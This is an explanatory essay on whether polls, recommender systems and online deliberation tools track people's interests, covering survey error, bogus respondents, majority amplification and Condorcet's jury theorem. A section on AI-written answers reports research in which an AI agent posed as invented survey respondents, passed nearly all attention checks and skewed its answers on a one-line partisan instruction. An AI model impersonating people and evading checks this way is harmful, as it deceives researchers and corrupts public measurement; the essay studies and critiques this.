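# Do preference-aggregation systems track people's interests or amplify majorities and noise?

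## What these systems measure, and what they are meant to measure

Preference aggregation combines what many people want, or appear to want, into one result. Elections and opinion polls do this, as do recommender systems that choose films or posts for each user and online deliberation tools, where members of the public propose ideas and vote on one another's proposals. The result may be a percentage, a ranking, a feed or a statement on behalf of a group, and governments and companies commonly treat it as a guide to what would serve the people whose preferences were combined. Because these systems record only behaviour, and not directly what would serve a person, treating the result this way assumes a link between the two. Economists, philosophers and political scientists were arguing about this link well before recommender systems existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

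### From a person to a result and back

American polling on health insurance is a simple case. Pollsters draw a sample of the population, offer each person a fixed set of answers and add up the responses, often giving extra weight to groups that respond less. The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, whom Althaus quotes in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, read the resulting percentages as directions to policymakers to establish universal health insurance and finance it through an employer mandate. A government that followed these directions would change the policy that pollsters ask about next time.

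Netflix works from a different kind of record, in effect a table with a row for every subscriber, a column for every film, and an entry wherever a subscriber has watched or rated something. Most cells are empty. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how an algorithm usually finds a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the pattern in such a table, and gives every person and item a position on them. Those positions yield a guess for each empty cell, and Netflix shows subscribers the films with the most favorable guesses. Since people mostly watch what they are shown, the guesses help determine which cells fill up next.

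The deliberation case is from Warren County, Kentucky, which in early 2025 asked residents what Bowling Green, its main city, should be like in 2050. It used Polis, a platform where people post short statements and mark each other's "agree", "disagree" or "pass". About one resident in ten took part, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, and they posted 3,940 ideas in a month. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the exercise, lists 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. On average, each participant voted on about 131 ideas, some 3 percent of the total. Sensemaker, a language-model tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then condensed the material into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and county leaders drew on it to choose priorities and recommend projects, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). In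 Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, the county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, said that redevelopment of the riverfront had "over 80% positive feedback", which he took as a sign of consensus.

These systems all follow the same steps. A person has an interest at stake and reveals something about it through an *expressed preference*, such as a survey answer, a vote, a click or an evening's viewing. A rule counts these preferences or predicts the missing ones to produce a result. Somebody acts on the result, and that action changes the preferences people express in the next round. Gorman's 80 percent comes from near the end of this process, so it doesn't directly show whether a new riverfront would serve the interests of the people of Bowling Green.

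### Preferences and interests

A *stated preference* is what people say they want when asked. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from what they do. A *considered preference* is what they favour after getting information and time to weigh it. Deliberative polls try to record this by briefing participants and letting them argue before asking them again. An *interest* can mean either what would in fact serve the person or what the person would want if informed and reflecting. The two usually agree, but they come from rival theories, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to check a poll or a feed against a better standard.

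The economist John Harsanyi held the second view. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he distinguished the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs, careless logic or passing emotion, but the standard for correcting them is still the person's own. Harsanyi called this principle preference autonomy. He thought that saying someone wants what is bad for them means that the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

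In Harsanyi's later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Ron has pneumonia and wants a drug that would do almost nothing, because he wrongly believes it is better than the one that would treat him best. A survey or a log of his purchases would record the wrong drug. With drug addiction, a person's daily behaviour suggests that they want the drug, but their settled judgement, which a request for treatment may reveal, is against taking it. Harsanyi sided with the settled judgement, whether it was for or against a drug. In his view, a dying patient who decides after reflection to keep taking addictive painkillers has an informed preference for them, and Freud, who refused them in order to think clearly, had an informed preference against them.

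People can also make fully informed choices that have little to do with their own good. Sen (1985) pointed out in *The Standard of Living* that people act for the national cause, a football team or a great-aunt, so treating every choice as a benefit to the chooser confuses choosing with benefiting. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malice and envy from the social total entirely, and these may persist however well informed people are. Even a perfect record of true preferences would therefore have needed some editing before he would add it up.

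Considered preferences come closest to Harsanyi's true preferences, but they are not the same. True preferences are hypothetical, and Harsanyi granted that nobody can observe them. A weekend of briefing supplies some facts and prompts some reflection, but it may not correct distortions that missing facts didn't cause.

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, but if only wants count, he loses nothing by being kept from them. Elster called preferences shaped this way adaptive preferences, and tried to separate them from preferences that change through learning. For example, a farm labourer might reluctantly move to the city and come to prefer it. Moving back to the farm should reverse that preference if the labourer merely got used to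 the city, but not if the labourer learned something about city life. Elster knew the test was imperfect, since addiction is also hard to reverse but isn't learning. It would still help to know what people prefer after they have lived with both options, but few polls or platforms collect that evidence.

Elster was describing an unconscious way of easing frustration. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that this is only one form of adaptation. Sen was concerned with poverty and subordination. People whom society treats badly may lack the courage to want what better-placed people want with ease, and they adjust their desires to what seems possible. Satisfying those small desires doesn't show that their lives are going well. Sen appealed instead to what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection". This sounds much like Harsanyi's standard, whose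 suitable state of mind could be stretched to rule out resignation as well as anger. The standard is hard to apply in practice, because an interviewer can give people facts but can hardly change the past that shaped their desires. Elster's fable and Sen's cases also don't show how many contented people have adapted in this way, only that contentment can't settle whether a person's life is going well.

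### Whether there is something to track

Some scholars conclude that expressed preferences are still the best evidence of interests, because people know things about their own lives that no official knows and because the other channels are worse. Althaus gives the example of the 1992 presidential election, which Bill Clinton won with 43 percent of the vote on a turnout of 55 percent, so that 76 percent of adults had either voted against him or not voted. A sample survey gives everyone an equal chance of inclusion, which is why Sidney Verba valued surveys. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion is stable and sensible even where individual answers are erratic. Althaus objects that political knowledge is both scarce and unevenly spread, so the totals can reflect some groups' opinions more than others'. Expressed preferences are still evidence of interests under this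 objection, but it gives reason to doubt that their faults cancel out in the total.

Sen's alternative was to look directly at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. One poor person may have more money and eat more than another, yet be more undernourished because of a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism. A doctor can establish who is worse off without asking either what they want. This is convincing for hunger and illness, but much less so for riverfronts. Sen conceded that when each of two lives has more of a different good, they can't be ranked until somebody weighs the goods against each other. Harsanyi would ask whose weights those are. The approach therefore seems strongest where deprivation is severe, which is also where adaptation makes preferences least trustworthy, and it offers little help in deciding which of two decent films a person should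 see.

Revel and Pénigaud doubt that there is a collective will that a result could match. First, defensible counting rules disagree. Suppose four of seven voters rank three candidates x, y, z; two rank them y, z, x; and one ranks them z, y, x. If only first choices count, x wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one (the Borda count), y beats x by nine points to eight. Second, preferences shift with the setting. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable. The two can produce different outcomes, and it isn't clear which is the group's real will. Third, theorists disagree about what a general will would be. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will has "no procedure-independent manifestation", and that the outputs of these tools should inform public debate but never bind it.

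Revel and Pénigaud speak of reasonable representations, which have to respond to real changes in what people want and can be wrong, so their view does not justify every result. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe is a useful test of it. The conference had more than 52,000 active participants online, passed their contributions to four citizen panels of 200 people each, and produced 49 proposals after debates in a plenary that included politicians. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper from a research workshop in Leiden, asks whether that outcome really represented what European citizens demanded. On Revel and Pénigaud's view, that question has no single answer. Their view does not weaken the white paper's other complaint, that nobody could follow how the citizens' input became the final list.

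The indeterminacy argument also applies more to groups than to individuals. The drug that would cure Ron is the same under any voting rule. The point about settings does apply to individuals, since it suggests that many people have no settled opinion to collect. But a person with no opinion on sewage treatment still has an interest in clean water. One can therefore give up the idea of a single collective will and still ask how well a result serves the people it covers.

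### Noise, systematic error and majority amplification

A result can fail those people in ways that need different fixes. *Noise* is error with no consistent direction, such as a misread question, a slip of the thumb, or chance differences in who was sampled. It tends to average out as numbers grow, so collecting more answers reduces it. Bowling Green's million votes come to about 263 per idea. If those 263 people were a random sample of residents, chance alone could move a figure of 80 percent by about five points either way, and halving that margin would take four times as many votes.

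The participants chose to take part, so they were not a random sample. If people who enjoy such exercises are also keener than their neighbours on riverfronts, the figure is too high, and adding more participants of the same sort will not lower it. This is *systematic error*, which pushes many answers in the same direction. The remedy depends on the source of the error. Organisers of a national successor to the Bowling Green exercise changed the sampling. In PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen describes recruiting five people at random from every congressional district, around 2,500 in all, and balancing the whole sample by age, race, party and education. This deals with self-selection, but if most of the public shared a mistaken belief, as Ron does, they would need better information instead.

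*Majority amplification* occurs when the larger group's preferences count for more than its share of people, or of what is at stake, would justify. It can happen even when every answer is accurate and everybody takes part. Suppose 100 people must choose between options A and B, and each option has a *utility* for each person, a number for how good it is for them, including how strongly they care.

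| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

A majority vote picks A over B by 60 to 40, even though A gives voters an average benefit of only 0.40, against 0.66 for B. Switching from A to B would take 0.1 from each of the sixty, or 6 units in total, and give 0.8 to each of the forty, or 32 units. The sixty decide the outcome although they have only about 16 percent of what is at stake. Neither more voters in the same proportions nor better information would change this. Fixing it requires another counting rule or a ballot that records how much people care. Theorists call the worst-case size of such losses *distortion*.

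The averages depend on the assumption that a tenth of a unit means the same for one person as for another. Votes contain no such comparison, as Sen (1999) stressed in the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, but any sum of utilities needs it, as the Nobel Prize announcement of Sen's award makes clear. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, thought the comparison meaningless. If we divide the forty's numbers by ten, nobody's ranking or vote changes, but A then has the higher average, 0.364 to 0.336.

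Harsanyi answered that people compare utilities all the time, for instance when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and must decide who needs it most. They imagine themselves in the other person's place, with the other person's tastes, and assume that underlying reactions are much alike. Harsanyi admitted that no observation can verify this assumption, but added that the same is true of the belief that other people have feelings. Sen argued that a rough comparison can be enough, since nobody needs an exact scale to judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. A rough comparison is also enough in the example above, since B keeps the higher average as long as a unit for one of the forty is worth more than about a fifth of a unit for one of the sixty.

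To justify deciding by the average, Harsanyi proposed choosing as if one had an equal chance of being any of the 100 people, which makes B the better bet. Sen objected that averages ignore how unequally the total is spread. Here that objection also favours B, because the worst-off person has 0.5 under B instead of 0.1.

The utilities must also describe interests and not just desires. If the forty have gone without B for so long that they no longer hope for it, they might rate it 0.2 even though it would still be worth 0.9 to them. The average rating would then be 0.40 for A and 0.38 for B. Even a rule that gives full weight to strength of feeling would then pick A, because the forty's ratings understate what B is worth to them.

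## What survey answers contain besides opinion

A survey answer depends on the person's opinion, the wording of the question, the setting and the effort the person makes. People sometimes answer without having an opinion. Althaus notes that people will give interviewers their views on even the most obscure policies. Asking the same people again is one way to find out how much such answers reflect real opinions.

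### Answers that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse published the best-known test of whether people give the same answers when asked again in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

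Some of these people had presumably changed their minds, but gradual change doesn't fit the results. If opinions drift, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart, and Converse found that they agreed about equally well. He concluded that the public divides, on any one issue, into people with firm opinions and people who answer more or less at random, whose apparent opinions he called *nonattitudes*. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse suggested that a few people really had changed sides on those.

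The figure of thirteen in twenty could arise even if 70 people in 100 answered by flipping a coin. The 30 with firm opinions would always match their earlier answers, and 35 of the 70 would match by luck, which makes 65 in 100. Random answerers are also hard to identify, because one in four will give the same answer three times running. Their answers are noise because they favour neither side, but they pull a percentage toward 50.

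Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that stable opinions measured with vague questions could produce the same data. A bad bathroom scale gives a different reading each time, and two readings of an unchanged weight will differ as much after two years as after four. When Achen estimated the measurement error in the survey answers and removed it statistically, the underlying opinions looked very stable. Educated and politically interested people's answers were also only a little more reliable than other people's, which suggested that the questions were at fault. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, published in 1974, used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that a person's answers can vary even when the attitude is real.

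Converse anticipated part of this objection. He found that people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it. A very vague question should have confused them too. This is good evidence that caring about an issue makes answers steadier, but it doesn't show that everyone else was answering at random.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have no ready-made answer to a policy question. They hold many considerations, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. Zaller (2012) wrote that this idea of "top-of-the-head attitudes" came from older studies, and he listed Achen's paper among his sources.

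Someone who has ten thoughts about a new riverfront, six in favour and four against, and answers from the first one that comes to mind will say yes 60 percent of the time. Two separate answers from this person will match only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), close to the 50 percent expected from coin flips, even though the person leans toward the riverfront. With nine thoughts in favour and one against, the answers would match 82 percent of the time. Converse's unstable respondents may therefore have included many people who were torn, whose answers still carried some information about what they wanted.

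The account also explains how the same process can produce either noise or systematic error. The error is noise when different people happen to think of different things, but systematic when a news story or an earlier question brings the same thing to everyone's mind.

### Wording, order and the habit of saying yes

In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley showed that an earlier question can change how people answer a later one. They asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36 percent said yes. Among other respondents, who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73 percent said yes, presumably because the earlier question had reminded them of fair play.

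Asking the questions in both orders shows that order affects the answers, but not which figure is closer to what people wanted. The 73 percent had thought about a principle that most of them accepted, so their answers may have been more considered. But the researchers chose to remind them of it, and a question about spies might have moved the answers the other way.

Inattention can produce order effects too. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an *opt-in* survey of 11,114 American adults that Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. People sign up for opt-in surveys themselves, usually for a small reward. One question asked respondents to choose between two statements about undocumented immigrants. When the statement that they should not be allowed to stay legally came first, 43 percent chose it, compared with 34 percent when it came second.

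If the nine-point gap between the two orders comes entirely from people who pick whatever is listed first, those people make up 9 percent of the sample. The 34 percent who chose the restrictive statement when it was listed second must then all belong to the attentive 91 percent, so about 37 percent of attentive people hold the restrictive view. A pollster who always listed that statement first would get 43 percent, which is about six points too high. Pew showed each order to half the sample, which gives an average of 38.5 percent and removes most of the systematic error. The gap averaged seven points across 13 such questions, and it fell to three after Mercer removed people who had failed checks for false answers.

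Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to say yes whatever the question is. In the same survey, 7 percent of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. In earlier Pew research, 1 to 2 percent of people in randomly recruited panels did something similar. This error is systematic, and it distorts results most where the true figure is small. If 7 percent of a sample says yes to everything, a view that half of the others hold will appear at 53.5 percent, and a view that 1 percent of them hold will appear at about 8 percent.

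In December 2023 an Economist/YouGov opt-in poll seemed to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll "almost certainly wrong" and cites Pew's work on respondents who don't answer in good faith. Pollsters can limit agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, by asking people to choose between two opposing statements or by reversing the statement for half the sample.

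### Opinions people hide

Attentive people sometimes give answers they know to be false. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants because of perceived social pressure. People who do this still want what they say they don't, unlike Elster's fox, which stops wanting the grapes it can't reach. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

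The error is systematic because the pressure pushes people toward whatever opinion seems acceptable. If that is the opinion of the apparent majority, a poll will overstate the majority's size, so the amplification begins before anyone counts the answers.

A *list experiment* lets people reveal a view without admitting to it. Suppose researchers show 500 people four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another 500 people, chosen at random, see the same four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.3 to the added statement and conclude that about 30 percent of people agree with it. If only 18 percent of a separate sample agree when an interviewer asks directly, the gap suggests that 12 percent are hiding their view.

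The method reduces systematic error but adds a lot of noise, because the harmless statements make the totals vary. If individual totals have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 30 percent is about plus or minus 12 points, so the whole gap in this example could be due to chance. Cutting the margin to three points would require 16 times as many people.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others. Careless respondents create a systematic error, whereas in many other designs their random answers are harmless noise. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one. If a tenth of the sample does this, the estimate will be 5 percent even when nobody holds the sensitive view.

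### Who answers, and what weighting can repair

Most people selected for a survey never answer it. In June 2026, Pew invited 4,069 members of its randomly recruited American Trends Panel to take a survey, and 86 percent did. But Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, which also counts the people who never joined the panel or later left it. The 1.8-point margin of error covers only random sampling error. If the 97 percent who didn't respond differed from those who did by five points on some question, the unadjusted result would be wrong by almost five points, however many people Pew interviewed.

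A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who don't respond resemble those who do. If the two groups differ in known ways, pollsters use *weighting*, which counts some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose half of all adults have degrees but 70 percent of respondents do. If 60 percent of the graduates who respond and 40 percent of the other respondents support a proposal, the raw result is 54 percent support. Weighting each group to count for half gives 50 percent, which is correct if the respondents in each group are typical of it.

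The non-graduates who answer may not be typical of all non-graduates. If true support among all non-graduates is 30 percent, because enthusiasts were more willing to answer, the correct total is 45 percent, but weighting will still give 50. Weighting can correct systematic error only to the extent that the traits used explain the difference between people who answer and people who don't. It also adds some noise. In this example, each non-graduate's answer counts for more than twice as much as a graduate's, which makes 1,000 interviews about as precise as 840 unweighted ones.

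A further problem with opt-in polls is that nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as saying that a margin of sampling error for such a poll is misleading. Courtney Kennedy, a vice president at Pew Research Center, was more lenient in the center's May 2026 *Q&A*. She said that opt-in polls can match randomly sampled ones on questions such as presidential approval among all adults, but often go wrong on young adults and rare behaviours.

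The main reason is *bogus respondents*, who answer without trying to be truthful so they can finish quickly and collect the reward. To find them, Mercer used questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. Ten percent of the sample said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had invented. Eighteen percent failed at least one of four such questions.

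Bogus respondents bias survey results rather than cancelling each other out. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because survey companies seek out those groups, and pollsters weight their answers as if those claims were true. They also seem to say they voted for whoever won, which inflates the winner's support for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. When asked about 2024, the respondents with the worst data preferred Donald Trump to Kamala Harris by about 30 points. In an earlier study, similar respondents claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points.

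In Pew's 2024 sample, Trump and Harris were tied at 48 percent before any screening, close to the true result. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris three points ahead, because her real supporters were overrepresented and the false Trump voters had offset this. An accurate total can therefore come from two systematic errors that happen to cancel out, and correcting only one makes the total less accurate.

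Another remedy, matching respondents to voter records, raised the average order effect from seven points to nine. It excluded the half of the sample who had refused to give a name and address, and those people were unusually careful respondents.

A larger sample does not protect a survey against fraudulent responses. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, reported a "quiet revival" in churchgoing based on two YouGov polls. Monthly attendance in England and Wales had apparently risen from 8 percent in 2018 to 12 percent, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Among people aged 18 to 24, the apparent rise was from 4 to 16 percent, according to Emma Fowle in Premier Christianity. Christopher Lamb reported for CNN that the polls covered 19,101 and 13,146 adults. A random sample of 13,146 would have a margin of error of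 little more than half a percentage point on the 12 percent figure.

YouGov later found fraudulent answers in the 2024 data, and the Bible Society withdrew the report. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that church attendance in Britain is below its pre-pandemic level and that YouGov will repeat the poll with tighter controls.

### Answers written by AI

Trap questions catch people who aren't paying attention, but they can miss AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that took surveys as an invented person with an age, income, education and home state. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks and never claimed an impossible experience, so Mercer's questions would probably not have caught it either.

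When a short instruction told the AI agent to favour one party but still report its assigned party accurately, its other answers changed. Its support for a Republican presidential candidate in 2028 was 38 percent with no instruction, 97 percent with a pro-Republican one and 1 percent with a pro-Democratic one. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. This result reflects the closeness of the race as much as it reflects AI, since 52 people are only about 3 percent of such a sample.

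AI answers can cause systematic error even when nobody intends to cheat, because answers from one model share that model's leanings, while careless humans make many different mistakes. With no instruction, Westwood's agent chose the Democratic candidate over the Republican by 56 percent to 38, although its invented people were 30 percent Democrats and 27 percent Republicans. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that written answers from language models were more alike and more positive than human ones, especially when describing social groups.

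How often survey answers come from AI is disputed, partly because people count different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, AI agents that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and AI agents that run their own accounts on a survey panel for long periods. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that a panel company can catch the third from account histories and device data. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey-takers, and another used to advise it.

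Chatbot use is clearly common in some online studies. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes one laboratory where up to 45 percent of submissions showed obvious signs of AI. It also cites a task on which up to 24 percent of workers used AI after researchers had asked them not to. In Mercer's survey, only about 1 percent of written answers were probably AI, though subtler ones may have gone undetected.

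Two preprints from 2026 give very different estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents and flagged 11 to 16 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but 1 percent or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models, and differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed its tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4 percent of humans tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4 percent of humans, about 4 to 40 percent of participants were agents.

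The low estimate comes from a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector correctly classified all 125 AI and 124 human surveys. It also reports Westwood's objections that outsiders can't check the tool and that the study used participants with high approval ratings. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood has not released his code. Both preprints find large differences between platforms, so a single figure for "online surveys" would mean little. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific study's lead author, said things were changing too fast for him to predict even a couple of months ahead.

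Even simple bots can flood a government consultation with answers. Britain's health department received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the department flagged 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as bot responses. Almost all of the flagged responses answered only three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9 percent of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting them would have created an overwhelming majority against the restrictions, but the department excluded them and the ban went ahead. Researchers who studied the case could neither verify the flagging nor find out who was responsible for the responses.

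Panel companies have mostly responded with identity checks and better detection. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes bank-grade identity checks and a bot detector that the company launched in February 2026. David Dutwin, who runs a rival panel recruited by random sampling, writes in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* (2026) that most large opt-in companies have said the problem may affect other panels but not their own. Detection may also get harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated whole respondents, although combining several behavioural clues helped. AAPOR has proposed changing its ethics code so that pollsters report the number of human responses (*Call for Comments*).

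Pew instead recruits people by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses, and nobody can volunteer or open a second account. Kennedy calculates that someone with five bots could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only about $22 from Pew's panel, whose members take fewer than two surveys a month. This removes most of the incentive for fraud, but Pew still has the 3 percent response rate and any differences its weights fail to capture.

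## When individual errors cancel in a majority and when they add up

Even a survey that recorded every opinion perfectly would record some mistaken ones, such as Ron's belief about his medicine. In a large group, such mistakes may cancel out or add up. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the simplest case in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet imagined a group voting between two options, exactly one of which is correct. A jury that must convict or acquit is the usual example. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

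P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right if all three are (21.6 percent) or if exactly two are (43.2 percent), for a total of 64.8 percent. Condorcet's theorem is that P(n) rises as n grows and approaches 1.

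| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.49 | 42% | 26% | 2% |

Among 1,001 voters who each have a 51% chance of voting correctly, the average number of correct votes is about 10 more than half, but chance typically moves the count by about 16. Among 10,001 such voters, the average is about 100 more than half, and chance typically moves the count by about 50. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the effect of chance grows only with its square root.

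When p is 0.49, the same arithmetic makes the majority more likely to be wrong as the number of voters grows. Majority rule amplifies a small tendency toward either the right or the wrong answer because it treats the side with more than half the votes as the answer. A poll that only gave the percentages would show roughly 51 or 49 percent however many people took part. A large majority doesn't show whether voters tend to be right or wrong, because voters who are right 60 percent of the time and voters who are right 40 percent of the time both split about 60 to 40.

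Under the theorem, a majority is likely to be right even if very few voters know anything. Suppose 2 percent of 10,001 voters know the right answer and the rest guess at random, as Converse thought many survey respondents did. On average 51 percent will vote correctly, and the majority will again be right about 98 percent of the time. Political economists call this the *miracle of aggregation*. It matters to them because Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to inform themselves, since one vote rarely decides anything, and the miracle, if it is real, makes most of that ignorance harmless.

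The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that the conclusion that larger groups do better depends on everyone being equally competent. If two people who are right 55 percent of the time join an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 70 percent of the time. It would take about 70 people like the newcomers, voting without the expert, to match the expert's accuracy. The most reliable rule would give the expert's vote nearly seven times the weight of a newcomer's, but using it requires knowing how competent each person is.

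### Voters whose interests conflict

Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s, dismissed the idea that elections have a correct answer. People's interests differ, so an option that is right for one voter may be wrong for another. *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller 1996) builds these differences into the theorem by letting the correct vote vary from person to person. Miller defines a voter's true interest as what the voter would prefer with complete information, which is close to Harsanyi's standard, and the correct outcome as the one that serves the larger group.

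Suppose A is in the interest of 60 percent of voters and B is in the interest of the other 40 percent. If each person votes for their own interest with probability 0.6, A gets 36 percent of the vote from its own side (0.6 × 0.6) and 16 percent from mistaken voters on B's side (0.4 × 0.4). A still wins with 52 percent, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 4. Equal rates of error always shrink the lead, because the larger group loses more votes to error than it gains from the smaller group's errors.

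Suppose people on A's side vote for their own interest with probability 0.55 and people on B's side with probability 0.8. A gets 33 percent of the vote from its own side and 8 percent from the other, so it loses with 41 percent. Every voter is more likely to be right than wrong about their own interest, but a larger electorate would make A's defeat more certain.

The general condition follows from the same sum. Let M be the larger group's share of voters, p the probability that its members vote for their own interest, and q the same probability for the smaller group. The larger group's option gets Mp + (1 − M)(1 − q) of the vote. Subtracting one half and rearranging leaves M(p − ½) − (1 − M)(q − ½). As long as p is above one half, this is positive when

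M / (1 − M) > (q − ½) / (p − ½)

To win, the larger group therefore needs an advantage in numbers that exceeds the smaller group's advantage in competence, measured as how far above 50 percent each group's accuracy is. In the example, A's side is 1.5 times as large as B's, but B's side is 6 times as far above 50 percent. If A's supporters are right 55 percent of the time, B's supporters need to be right only slightly more than 57.5 percent of the time to win. Miller concluded that unequal information threatens majority interests far more than general ignorance does.

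Miller counts B's victory as an error because it goes against most people's interests, but it isn't always a bad result. In the earlier example of 100 people, B was better on average because the forty had much more at stake. People with more at stake have more reason to inform themselves, and Miller notes that an intense minority can beat an apathetic majority by making fewer mistakes. This can partly make up for a ballot that doesn't record how strongly people feel. But this correction is unreliable, because how informed people are also depends on their education and spare time, and the better-informed group may have less at stake.

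### Quizzes and simulated elections

Miller first tested whether individual errors cancel by using 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates over about 20 years. For each test he added an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to every question. Real students got 61.7 percent right on average, while the imaginary student got 86.6 percent, beat the class average on every test and had a median rank of third. The best real student in each class averaged 92.1 percent.

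The mistakes that remained followed a pattern. Some questions had an appealing wrong answer that attracted a large share of the class, and when Miller reused a question in a later term, the new students clustered on the same answers. A bigger class would not have helped with those questions.

Miller then turned to the American National Election Studies of 1984 and 1988, in which interviewers asked people where the presidential candidates and parties stood. On average across 16 such questions, 51 percent of people put the two sides in the right order, 10 percent reversed them, and 39 percent saw no difference or had no answer. On all 16, more people chose the right order than the wrong one. Only 15.5 percent of respondents in 1984 and 11.5 percent in 1988 got all eight questions right that year.

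To bring in conflicting interests, Miller simulated a referendum on each issue from people's stated positions. He then simulated an election in which the same people voted for whichever candidate they thought was closer to them. The same side won both votes on 12 of the 16 issues. In the 1984 data, 54.3 percent of people with a clear view took the more popular side on government aid to minorities, but the candidate on that side got only 47.7 percent of the simulated vote. Kenneth Allen had used a similar method on ten issues from 1964 and found three reversals.

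All four of Miller's reversals occurred where the majority was below 55 percent, and in each case the smaller side knew the candidates' positions better. On aid to minorities, the better-informed side also had lower incomes, so the privileged aren't always better informed. Larger majorities still won despite the same kind of error. For example, the majority on involvement in Central America shrank from 68.4 percent to 59 percent.

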